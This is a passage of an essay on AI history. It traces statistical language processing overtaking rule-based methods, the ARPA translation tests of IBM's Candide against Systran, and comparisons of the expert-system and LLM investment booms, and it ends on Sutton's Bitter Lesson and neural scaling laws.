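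The researchers then developed SPATTER, a parser (a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure) that learned from sentences people had marked with their structure. Its author, David Magerman, reported in 1995 that it did significantly better on computer manuals than IBM's existing parser, which relied on an expert-written grammar. Marking sentences was still a lot of work, but it eased the knowledge acquisition bottleneck because people who could read English could do most of it, even if they couldn't state its rules.

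### Candide against Systran

Translation was a harder test for statistical methods. From 1992 to 1994 ARPA funded three research systems and compared them with systems already in regular use. IBM's Candide was the statistical one. Its obvious rival for French was Systran, a rule-based commercial system that some people considered the best in the world.

White and O'Connell, in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, describe the 1993 test. Each French system translated 22 articles of 300 to 500 words, 14 of them about company mergers and the rest general news. Eleven native English speakers, who were not translators, judged the results, and none of them saw two translations of the same article. They made three kinds of judgement:

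- For fluency, they rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on whether it was well-formed English, without seeing a correct translation.
- For adequacy, they had an expert's translation cut into fragments of about 11 words, and rated from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning the machine's version contained.
- For comprehension, they answered multiple-choice questions using only the machine's version.

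In an example from the slides *MT Evaluation The DARPA measures and MT Proficiency Scale*, the expert's translation is "There was considerable security" and the machine's is "The security was important." A judge had to decide how much of the meaning the machine's version preserved.

The fluency and adequacy scores below come from *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994). The organisers had judges re-rate the 1992 translations by the 1993 method, so the scores for the two years are comparable.

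| | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Novice human translators | – | 0.833 | – | 0.840 |

Each score is the average rating divided by 5, so the lowest possible score is 0.2. In 1993, Candide's average adequacy rating was about 3.4 out of 5, against 3.7 for Systran. Candide's translations were in slightly better English but conveyed less of what the French said, so someone who read only the English could easily have thought Candide the better translator. Judges answered 81% of the comprehension questions correctly from Systran's translations and 73% from Candide's.

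In one year Candide cut Systran's lead in adequacy from 0.111 to 0.073, even though Systran was improving too. It also seemed to help novice translators, who took 62.5% as long when they started from its drafts and produced work of very slightly higher quality. The organisers later stopped comparing translation with and without machine drafts because, as White, O'Connell and O'Mara explain in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, the results depended too much on the translator's skill and on how convenient the software was.

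The January 1994 test had 20 French articles, 30 judges and more commercial systems. Judges answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly using Candide's translations and 68% using Systran's, the lowest figure for any French system. Systran had been ahead of Candide only months earlier and had improved since, so the result probably depended a good deal on the choice of articles and questions. XLT, another commercial system, beat Candide on all three measures. In August 1994 the organisers used 100 news articles, and White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, concluded that Candide was comparable to the mature commercial systems.

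*Stone Soup and the French Room* (Wilks, 1994) is the best-known sceptical reading of the early results. Wilks, a long-standing advocate of symbolic methods, accepted that Candide had done better than many sceptics expected, but pointed out that it had not equalled Systran and that its quality varied more from text to text. He also thought IBM's progress was less remarkable than it looked, because the project had taken about four years to reach this level and Systran's French system had taken three or four years to reach about the same point.

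Wilks also argued that translation using statistics alone had stopped improving when about 40% of sentences were acceptable, and that IBM had then turned to linguistic knowledge. He compared the statistics to the stone in the folk tale of stone soup, in which a traveller promises soup made from a stone and persuades the villagers to add everything that gives it flavour.

Berger and colleagues confirm that by 1993 Candide contained a good deal of hand-written knowledge. Before translating, it reduced French verbs to their infinitives, so that examples of "parle" also helped with "parlent". It translated names and numbers by rule, and in training it rearranged phrases such as "my aunt's pen" to look more like French. In IBM's own test on 100 short sentences from parliament, Candide translated 45 correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993.

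This is good evidence against a purely statistical approach with the data and computers of the time, but weaker evidence against IBM, whose researchers had written from the start that they hoped to add grammar. The disagreement was largely about whether statistics or linguistic rules should control the translation. Candide used linguistic rules to prepare the text and probabilities to choose the final translation.

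White, however, concluded from the whole series that the systems with the most "training" did best, whatever their method. He counted as training both Candide's millions of sentence pairs and the dictionaries that Systran's staff had built up over years. On this view, the tests compared how much knowledge the systems had as much as how they used it.

### Why researchers preferred the statistical system

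If Candide only matched the commercial systems, the ARPA tests can't by themselves explain why researchers switched to statistical methods. But the comparison looks different to someone choosing which research to pursue. The table gives the January 1994 scores for the three projects ARPA funded, next to the best system in regular use for the same language. The organisers had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so they can't be compared directly with the 1993 scores.

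| Research system | Method | Translates from | Fluency | Best rival's fluency | Adequacy | Best rival's adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | Statistical | French | 0.524 | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.786 |
| Pangloss | Knowledge-based and linguistic | Spanish | 0.176 | 0.520 | 0.377 | 0.719 |
| Lingstat | Mixed | Japanese | 0.114 | 0.211 | 0.147 | 0.223 |

Pangloss, built by three universities, was the closest to the knowledge-based approach that AI courses taught. It was far behind the system that the Pan American Health Organization used for Spanish, while Candide was fairly close to the best French system. This is not a clean comparison of methods, because the languages differ and IBM had worked on Candide longer than the other teams had on their systems. Still, a young researcher or a funding officer looking at these figures would have had good reason to back statistics.

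Rule-based translation had also disappointed its own supporters. Way quotes Makoto Nagao, who in 1984 had proposed translating by analogy with stored examples. Nagao thought rule-based systems were hard to improve because nobody could be confident which rules to change, or how, to handle a particular expression. DEC's staff had the same trouble with XCON.

According to Way, statistical translation dominated research by about 2000. It reached everyday use several years later. Google ran most of its online translation on Systran's software until 2007, when it moved to a statistical system of its own, nearly two decades after the reviewer's verdict. In 2016 it began to replace that system with a neural network.

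### How quickly the papers changed

*Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) measured this change across about 12,500 computational linguistics papers. It used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same papers. For example, a topic whose most common words include "model", "probability" and "corpus" is about probabilistic models. The topic model estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic, and the researchers averaged these estimates for each year from 1978 to 2006.

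The share for probabilistic models began to rise around 1988. Hall and colleagues looked at the ten papers from that year that scored highest on probabilistic models and the related topic of classification. Six were about speech or came from people who had already published on it, including the groups at IBM and AT&T. Five of the ten appeared at COLING and only one at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. COLING seems to have been the more open of the two conferences, even though one of its reviewers had been hostile to IBM's work.

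The share of papers about meaning fell steeply from 1978 to 2001. These papers included work on understanding stories, turning sentences into logic and telling apart the senses of a word. Research on translation and dialogue also changed. Dialogue researchers moved away from theories of what speakers are planning and towards systems for commercial use.

The model counts words, so it can't distinguish papers that used probabilities well from papers that only discussed them. The result also depends on which papers are in the collection. Papers on speech recognition jumped between 1989 and 1994, the same years that DARPA ran a series of speech and language workshops whose papers are included. But the shift to probabilistic methods outlasted the workshops, and other counts also show it.

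Church plots the proportion of statistical papers at ACL meetings using two independent surveys, by Bob Moore and by Jelinek, and both show a dramatic rise. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) reports that ACL conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few papers of any other kind ten years later. Church had only wanted "a seat at the table" and came to think that the statistical movement had succeeded too well, leaving little room for anything else.

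These counts cover research on language, and other parts of AI changed at different speeds.

### What moved the field besides accuracy

Common tests let newcomers get around hostile reviewers. A judge in the ARPA tests didn't need an opinion about whether statistics was science. Grammar researchers did something similar when a committee led by Ezra Black of IBM agreed on PARSEVAL, a standard way to score parsers. Once groups share a test, they can see whether a change helps without first agreeing on a theory. But work that doesn't raise the score becomes hard to publish, which Church and Liberman see as a serious problem in later research.

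Common tests required common data. In 1987 Jelinek visited DARPA to ask for a large collection of American text. He thought a university should hold it, because the owners of useful texts would charge a company as rich as IBM too much. The result was the Linguistic Data Consortium, founded at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992. According to Church, researchers in the early 1980s considered a million words a large collection, and a decade later many laboratories had hundreds of millions. Church and Mercer called this growth in data perhaps the most immediate reason for the revival of statistical methods.

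Computers also became cheap enough to train statistical models. Training Candide took about 3,600 processor-hours, or roughly ten days on each of IBM's fifteen workstations. Wilks complained that translating a ten-word sentence took an hour. But in 1993 IBM's researchers wrote that the work was "within the computational grasp of anyone with a well-equipped workstation".

Church gives the AI winter much of the credit. After 1987 research money was scarce, and people were ready to listen to anyone who promised modest, dependable results. He and his colleagues proposed setting aside the hardest problems and working on simpler ones, such as labelling words by part of speech. He thinks the steady results that followed kept funding fairly steady too.

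Speech researchers had largely changed their minds before the winter began, so it can't be the whole explanation. The Linguistic Data Consortium didn't exist yet either, but speech had other advantages. A recording has a correct transcript, so anyone can score a recogniser, and IBM was large enough to collect its own data and buy its own computers. Grammar and translation followed when data, computing power and ways of scoring became available for them. The winter probably sped up the change by weakening the competition.

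People also carried the methods into the field. Jelinek and some of his colleagues came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels, and treated speech and translation as messages to decode. They taught their methods in a course in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986. Jelinek became famous for remarking that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, but by his own account the three linguists lent to the speech group went back to their old department.

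### Was this a paradigm shift?

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in 1962 that a mature science works within one paradigm until its methods fail on too many problems. A crisis follows, and the field moves to another paradigm with its own vocabulary and standards. Supporters of the old and new paradigms then find it hard to judge each other's work, and some of the old questions may no longer seem worth asking.

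Much of this fits Kuhn's account of paradigm change. The COLING reviewer objected that the work wasn't science, and Brown's audience couldn't think of a technical question about it. Hall and colleagues studied vocabulary because Kuhn expected a field's vocabulary to change with its paradigm, though they note that he meant his theory only for very large shifts. Way quotes the linguist Pius ten Hacken, who found signs of a crisis at COLING in 1988. Expensive projects considered state of the art had failed to produce anything usable, and most translation researchers there refused to take the problem seriously.

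Some researchers also switched from symbolic methods to statistics, including Eugene Charniak, who had worked on language understanding. Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011) reports his view that he and many others had taken a "false track" in believing that logic was the right mathematics for language.

Some of the people who led the shift to statistical methods had read Kuhn and followed his advice. Church and Liberman learned from him that a new paradigm needs some promising early results and must leave plenty of work for students. They were encouraged when younger researchers liked their ideas more than senior ones did. Kuhn's theory describes the episode well partly because these researchers used it as a guide, so the fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

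Kuhn's account fits this history worst in its claim that paradigms are hard to compare. ARPA's judges compared Candide and Systran on the same articles without knowing anything about either method. The two approaches also mixed easily, and Candide itself used rules for verbs. Statistical work on language had already been popular in the 1950s. Church and Liberman now regret describing the history as a series of rebellions, because there was usually room for several approaches at once, and sometimes one person used more than one. The change looks Kuhnian in who held influence and which problems people worked on, but much less so in whether the two sides could test their claims against each other.

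Researchers who had wanted to explain how people understand stories, or how a speaker's plans shape a conversation, found fewer colleagues working on these problems. Church reports that John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive and a sharp critic of speech research, had warned about something like this in 1969. Pierce thought pattern matching was a kind of artful deception, which tends to succeed sooner than science. On that view, researchers could get better scores every year without learning much about language.

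The new approach also succeeded partly because its aims were narrower. Simon and Feigenbaum had promised machines that could replace experts or whole occupations. The statistical researchers of the 1990s promised to label words, transcribe speech and translate parliamentary debates a little better each year, and they did. They won the field without claiming to be near general intelligence. When their successors began to make such claims, they revived an ambition that the statistical researchers had mostly set aside, and the successes of the 1990s provide little evidence about whether those claims are right.

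Researchers returned to questions about meaning. Hall and colleagues already saw the decline in this work level off after 2001. Wilks wrote in 1994 that he could not imagine anyone summarising documents or answering questions by purely statistical methods, and LLMs now do both. He also doubted that statistics could determine who fell in "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall", but LLMs can handle such sentences and Lenat's example about the police and the demonstrators.

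Wilks's doubt was mainly practical. He accepted that any regularity in language would show up in a large enough body of text, but he thought three words were the realistic limit for a model's history. His example of an obvious impossibility was a model with a history of 75,000 words, which he thought would make it trivial to generate whole novels. The largest current LLMs can take in several times that much text, but writing a good novel is still hard for them.

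## The view that today's boom repeats the 1980s

Senator compares LLMs with expert systems, asking what happened to expert systems once people understood their limits and whether the same is likely to happen to LLMs. His comparison doesn't address whether LLMs can reason or will reach general intelligence. Other writers add an economic argument that the present boom will end badly for its investors.

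### What the two booms have in common

In both booms, people took impressive demonstrations as proof of a general method, as many companies did with XCON. An older example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. It could converse in typed English about coloured blocks on a simulated table, and could work out whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing supporting it. Researchers hoped that its techniques would lead to programs that understood language in general. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that the famous dialogue followed a careful script and that the program never worked reliably, even when the subject was its blocks.

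The modern counterpart is the belief that larger versions of today's models will reach AGI. Senator's example is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), a report on early experiments with GPT-4. He thinks the release of GPT-5 in 2025 made people more sceptical. Gary Marcus, the critic of LLMs who wrote with Lenat, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had basically sold GPT-5 as AGI, "and it just isn't". But LLMs are much easier to check than SHRDLU was, because anyone can give one a new problem. A scripted demonstration would therefore not mislead people for long.

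Specialists were scarce in both periods. Senator recalls that articles on expert systems in the mid-1980s assumed that qualified AI scientists could pick their projects from many willing sponsors. He thinks this attitude put some sponsors off. Today, companies have drawn researchers out of universities, partly because large models need equipment that few universities can afford.

Both booms also needed special hardware, but the parallel is weak. Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mostly to research laboratories. Today's AI chips are made by some of the world's richest companies, and cloud providers rent them out as part of ordinary computing services. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, can spread its design costs over millions of them. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, sold too few to do the same.

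Senator's evidence that one technique is crowding out others comes from paper titles at AAAI, a leading AI conference. LLMs appeared in one title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At the first AAAI conference, in 1980, eight titles contained "expert" or "expert system". But the conference is now much larger. It accepted about 3,000 papers in 2025, so fewer than one title in ten mentioned LLMs. Many papers about LLMs don't mention them in the title, though.

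The same kind of count shows how quickly a label can fall out of use. At AAAI's companion conference for applications in use, six of 30 titles included the word "expert" in 1989, and one of 17 did in 1995. In 2025, LLMs appeared in four of nine titles.

### Three ways a boom can end

Senator describes three possible endings:

- **Disillusionment:** People had unrealistic expectations, so money dries up, companies close their pilot projects and researchers stop calling their work AI. He thinks this happened to expert systems.
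- **Realism:** The boom deflates slowly as people learn which jobs the technology suits.
- **Explosion:** The technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

He hopes for realism, which he thinks is by far the most likely outcome. LLMs would become one tool among many, and new ideas would take over research. He also describes two extremes. Larger models might reach AGI, or companies might race to release products they don't understand, causing a disaster that brings heavy regulation and ends the funding.

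His prediction rests on what happened to expert systems, which survived as features of databases and other software. He argues that an AI technique is often most useful as a component because it handles only part of a job. A program that solved medical diagnosis would not save doctors much time, since diagnosis is a small part of their work. Several agents may handle an airline booking over several days, so the shared database matters more than a clever program for any one step.

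But a component can be very successful. Relational databases are part of almost every large company's software, and Haigh ranks Oracle, which sells them, among the world's most successful businesses. LLMs also cover a much wider range of work than any expert system did. MYCIN could advise only on infections, while one LLM can write code, summarise a contract and answer customers' questions, so LLMs may be able to take over more of the steps in a job.

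### Marcus's forecast of poor profits

Marcus makes a more specific forecast about hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) describes his June 2026 article in the Financial Times. He argued that these companies are all building more or less the same product, so none can keep a technical lead and all have to cut prices while paying for ever larger data centres. He compared them to airlines, which have small margins, strong competition and high costs, and depend on other companies for their hardware. Some investors hope that surplus data centres would stay useful after a crash, as railways did, but Marcus pointed out that chips lose their value as better ones appear.

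Marcus first made this argument in 2023, and much of it has held up. In November 2026, he fairly observed in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that prices had fallen, competition had increased and profits remained elusive. He cited a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models alone cost $10 billion to develop. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*, he quoted the company's share prospectus: "We expect our costs will increase over time and our losses will continue".

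Marcus's dates have been much less reliable. In August 2024, he wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he had just predicted a collapse in 2025 and now expected one within "days or weeks". No collapse came then or in 2025. He later called September 2025 the peak and 2026 the likely year of collapse. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and Oracle's 35%. On 16 November, he wrote in *Game over, man?* that the bubble looked to have popped.

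Three days later, Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest initial public offering on record. They closed the first day up 17%, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, December 2026).

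Marcus acknowledges that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. The November fall also had causes unrelated to LLMs, among which he lists the American elections and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after reports about his personal conduct. Marcus expected Nvidia's interim head to stop lending so freely to the companies that buy its chips, but Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

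### Money and use in the two periods

The table compares the two booms. Today's investment figure comes from Senator, who takes it from Stanford's AI Index, and the figure for spending on data centres and equipment is from Ma. DSHR's Blog (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives its number of users. The Census Bureau's figure for business use comes from Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the last figure is from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*.

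| | Expert-system boom | LLM boom |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | About $1 billion a year around 1985 | $252 billion in 2024, and over $700 billion expected from the largest companies in 2026 |
| Sales | $74 million of expert-system products in 1985, and about $400 million for all AI in 1990 | $13.07 billion for OpenAI alone |
| Users | About 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988, and 440 working systems in a survey of papers up to 1993 | 1.2 billion people a week for OpenAI's products |
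| Business use | Very little among British organisations surveyed | A quarter of US businesses |
| Effect on profits | DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year | 37% of companies report some effect, no more than a year earlier |

Adjusted for inflation, $1 billion in 1985 was worth about $3 billion in 2024, so investment in AI was more than eighty times as high in 2024 as in 1985. The comparison is rough because Stanford's figure includes mergers and every kind of AI. Similarly, OpenAI alone sells about thirteen times as much as the whole AI industry did in 1990. LLMs have far more users than expert systems ever did, though many of OpenAI's users pay nothing.

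Sales are still small compared with spending. OpenAI spent 44% of its revenue on sales and marketing. *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report that the company's revenue is $20 billion below an earlier projection. Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs argues, in a transcript on Climateer Investing's *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), that the economics look more doubtful than they did two years earlier because chipmakers are still the main companies to profit.

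Customers have not gained much measurable profit either. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October 2026 that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". This is compatible with McKinsey's 37%, because a company can notice an effect too small to show up in national figures. Senator's point about doctors may explain part of the weak payoff, since speeding up one step of a job saves little if the other steps take as long as before.

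*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) discusses another explanation, the productivity J-curve. Companies first spend money on things like training staff and reorganising work, which lowers their measured productivity, and the gains come later. Both optimists and pessimists would therefore expect weak profits in the first few years.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Senator repeats a widely quoted figure from MIT's NANDA project, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. For *The GenAI Divide* (2025), the report behind the figure, Challapally, Pease and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for specific business tasks, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into regular use.

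The other 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four got a tool into regular use. General tools such as ChatGPT did better, and nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying them. The report is easy to misread because its summary also says that only 5% of pilots were producing millions of dollars in value, though a pilot can be useful without producing that much.

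The study is also small and dates from the first half of 2025, so it is poor evidence about companies in late 2026. It does suggest that getting a tool from trial into daily work is hard, as it was with expert systems, many of which never got beyond a prototype.

### Is it a bubble?

Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN that the AI boom is "already a bubble," according to *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026). He pointed to spending on AI infrastructure, which some estimates put as high as $800 billion a year.

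*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no bubble in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025. Chen and colleagues argue that the usual tests, which look for prices that rise at an accelerating rate, raise too many false alarms when technology really is improving. They removed the part of the price rise that productivity, IT spending and patents could explain, and tested what was left. By the same method, the dot-com boom still showed a bubble, concentrated between December 1999 and March 2000.

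This is less reassuring than it sounds. A boom can itself raise spending on technology, as Chen and colleagues recognise, so the method may treat excessive investment, which is what worries Gensler and Marcus, as a good reason for high prices. The data also end before the much larger spending of 2026.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) draws the parallel with the 1980s more directly, using a mathematical model of how a technology spreads through a network of users, with demand that depends on hype and reputation. In the model, booms and crashes generally grow larger with each cycle. The model shows how such cycles could arise, but it can't establish whether the present boom is part of one.

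A crash now would do far more damage than the one in the late 1980s. Investors put about $180 million into the best-known Lisp-machine and expert-system startups. *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (Horan, 2026) reports that seven companies closely linked to generative AI gained $16 trillion in value in three years and make up a third of the value of all listed US companies. The boom also depends partly on debt. Fortune (2026) reports that Oracle has nearly $130 billion in debt and $260 billion in lease commitments for AI projects that have not yet begun. Much of this is to serve OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle.

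### A market crash and a failed method

Investors can lose money on a technology that works. Many internet companies went bankrupt after 2000, but internet use kept growing. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* concludes that real technology did not prevent widespread overvaluation. Most expert-system companies also failed. Businesses kept using rules under other names, but those rules never became generally intelligent, and adding millions more in Cyc did not help. The two crashes looked similar to investors, even though the internet went on to transform the world and rule-based systems settled into narrow jobs.

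Senator's three endings combine what happens to investors with what happens to the technology, though one can do well while the other does badly. He counts the internet as an explosion "with growing pains", which hides this difference.

In an undated post about the bubble, Marcus argues that LLMs can't be reliable without better internal models of the world, and that without reliability, profits are limited. If he is right, a crash would be some evidence of a technical fault. But his comparison with airlines suggests a different cause. Aeroplanes work extremely well, yet airlines make little money because they compete on price. LLMs could likewise keep improving while most of the benefit goes to customers.

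These explanations lead to different predictions about use. Customers would give up on LLMs if unreliability were the main problem, but would look for cheaper ones if the problem were price competition. So far the second is closer to what has happened. Landymore describes companies limiting their spending or mixing in cheaper Chinese models, while the share of US businesses using AI is still rising gradually.

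A crash could still slow the technology down. Few companies could pay to train new LLMs without investors, whereas IBM's researchers built Candide on fifteen workstations. Researchers can also abandon a method for reasons other than its limits. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) describes the computer scientist James Hendler's view that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. If research on LLMs shrank after a crash, that alone would not show that the method had reached its limit.

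## The view that learning and computing power win

The collapse of expert systems can also be a reason for optimism about LLMs, because the methods that replaced hand-written rules learn from data, as LLMs do. The usual reference for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

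Sutton starts from the falling price of computing. He argues that researchers tend to work as if their computing power will never grow, so they try to improve a program by adding what people know about the task. This helps at first, and the researchers find it satisfying. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake the program full of human knowledge. The two methods he has in mind are learning and search, where search means looking ahead through many possible moves or answers. He accepts that human knowledge and computing power could work together in principle, but argues that in practice, time spent on one is taken from the other, and built-in knowledge makes programs too complicated to benefit fully from faster machines.

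Sutton's division differs from the one between symbolic AI and statistical learning. Search was one of symbolic AI's main tools, and his first example, Deep Blue, was a symbolic program that relied little on learning. He objects to building in human knowledge, which is what Feigenbaum and Lenat thought mattered most.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. Because a search has to stop somewhere, the program also needed a way to score the positions it reached. Its scoring function recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the team set most of their values by hand. Grandmasters also prepared its openings. Enormous search combined with a good deal of chess knowledge succeeded where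 programs that relied on knowledge and searched less had not, but the match does not show that the knowledge was useless.

Go is a better case for Sutton. Early Go programs relied on human understanding of the game because there are too many possible moves to search them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. People still supplied the rules, so the program always knew exactly what position a move would lead to, an advantage that few real problems offer.

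Sutton's account of speech recognition is too simple. He describes DARPA's contest in the 1970s as a win for statistical methods, much as Jelinek did, but the only system to meet the project's targets in 1976 was Carnegie Mellon's Harpy. Harpy searched a large network of possible sentences, which its builders had compiled from hand-written grammar and pronunciations. Statistical methods did not clearly win until the following decade, and they still relied on some hand-built parts. Sutton is right over the longer run, because deep learning (neural networks with many layers) removed much of the remaining hand-built structure.

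Early vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and later ones used measurements that researchers had designed for small image patches. AlexNet and its successors learned what to look for from labelled pictures. Their designers still built in convolution, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so that a network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each position.

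The pattern is real, but Sutton chose his own cases and did not count the exceptions. His cases also had clear measures of success, and either plenty of examples to learn from or a game that a program could play against itself without limit. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale has kept winning and asks at what point problems become too unlike these for this to continue.

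Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the pattern exists because scarce memory and processing power once forced programs to work with a drastically simplified description of the world and use explicit reasoning to make up for what it left out. Sun compares this to a traffic light, which reduces the activity at a junction to three colours so that a driver can decide quickly. Self-driving cars that tracked every vehicle might not need the light. On this account, hand-written symbols were a sensible response to limited computing power, and richer learned models reduce the need for them. Sun still expects people to need symbols to check and regulate AI systems.

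### The argument for more data

Ten years before Sutton's essay, three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, made the related argument that simple models with a great deal of data do better than elaborate models with less. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), they wrote that language was too irregular for neat theories like those in physics, and that researchers should accept this and use as much text as they could get. Google had already published counts of word sequences, up to five words long, from a trillion words of web text.

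They also had an explanation for why speech recognition and translation had done so well. These tasks are not especially easy, but people perform them every day for their own reasons and leave behind transcripts and translations that a program can learn from. The records of the Canadian parliament, which IBM used for Candide, are an example.

Sutton wants programs to discover things for themselves, while Halevy, Norvig and Pereira wanted them to use what people had already written. LLMs start with human text, so they fit the Google researchers' argument better than Sutton's.

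### Scaling laws

Sutton gave no figures for how much more computing power helps. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured it for transformers. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on up to 23 billion tokens of text. They then recorded the loss, which is the average penalty for predicting the next token badly. With enough data and training, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

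L = (88 trillion / N)^0.076

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the right token. Doubling the model to 3 billion parameters gives 2.19, or about 11%. Each doubling multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which cuts it by about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computing power, each of which holds when nothing else limits the model.

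| What grows | Exponent | Effect of doubling it on the loss | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.076 | 5% lower | About 9,000 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6% lower | About 1,500 times |
| Computing | 0.050 | 3% lower | About 1 million times |

These returns were small but regular. The law for computing held as the amount of computing grew a hundred million times, and the shape of the network made little difference. A laboratory could therefore train small models to predict how well a very expensive one would do. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the laws' influence to this. Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to level off eventually, but saw no sign of it in their data.

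### How later work changed the laws

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computing on a bigger model. Under their formula, ten times the computing should go to a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training text should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for a tenfold increase in computing. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of the earlier model Gopher and four times the training text. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests.

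Their result led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two. Developers now often go well past 20 because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run. The best ratio also depends on the text, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites work in which it was lower for better data.

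Another revision matters more for forecasts. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because a writer could often have chosen a different word, so the loss has a floor above zero. Kaplan's formulas left this out. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show that ignoring the floor can make the exponents look less than half their real size. Their fit to the Chinchilla data, with D for the number of training tokens, is:

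L = 1.817 + 478/N^0.347 + 2,144/D^0.367

The exponents are much larger than in 2020, but they apply only to the part of the loss above the floor. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97, which is 0.16 above the floor. Doubling both the model and the text takes four times the computing and lowers the loss by about 0.03, or less than 2%. The 2020 law for computing would have predicted a 7% reduction. These figures are a rough guide, because Barkeshli and colleagues found that a formula of this kind fits the data worse than other methods do, and Chinchilla is larger than the models used to fit the formula.

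A model can be close to the lowest possible loss and still have much to learn. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or depend on a writer's arbitrary choice. A model that learns to finish a calculation correctly instead of guessing may improve on only a few tokens in a long page.

A regular scaling law does not by itself show that intelligence is growing. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks, which are sequences of random hops between linked points on a network. These sequences have no meaning, and a model can learn only a table of which points lead to which. The loss still fell as a power of model size and data, and the fit was nearly as good as it is for language, sometimes better.

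The exponents do seem to depend on the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent for data from how quickly the link between two tokens in a text weakens with distance and how much a longer context helps to predict the next token. The predictions closely matched experiments with small models. This is a step towards explaining the laws, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats the laws as descriptions of particular ranges, outside which the slopes can change.

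### Scaling reinforcement learning

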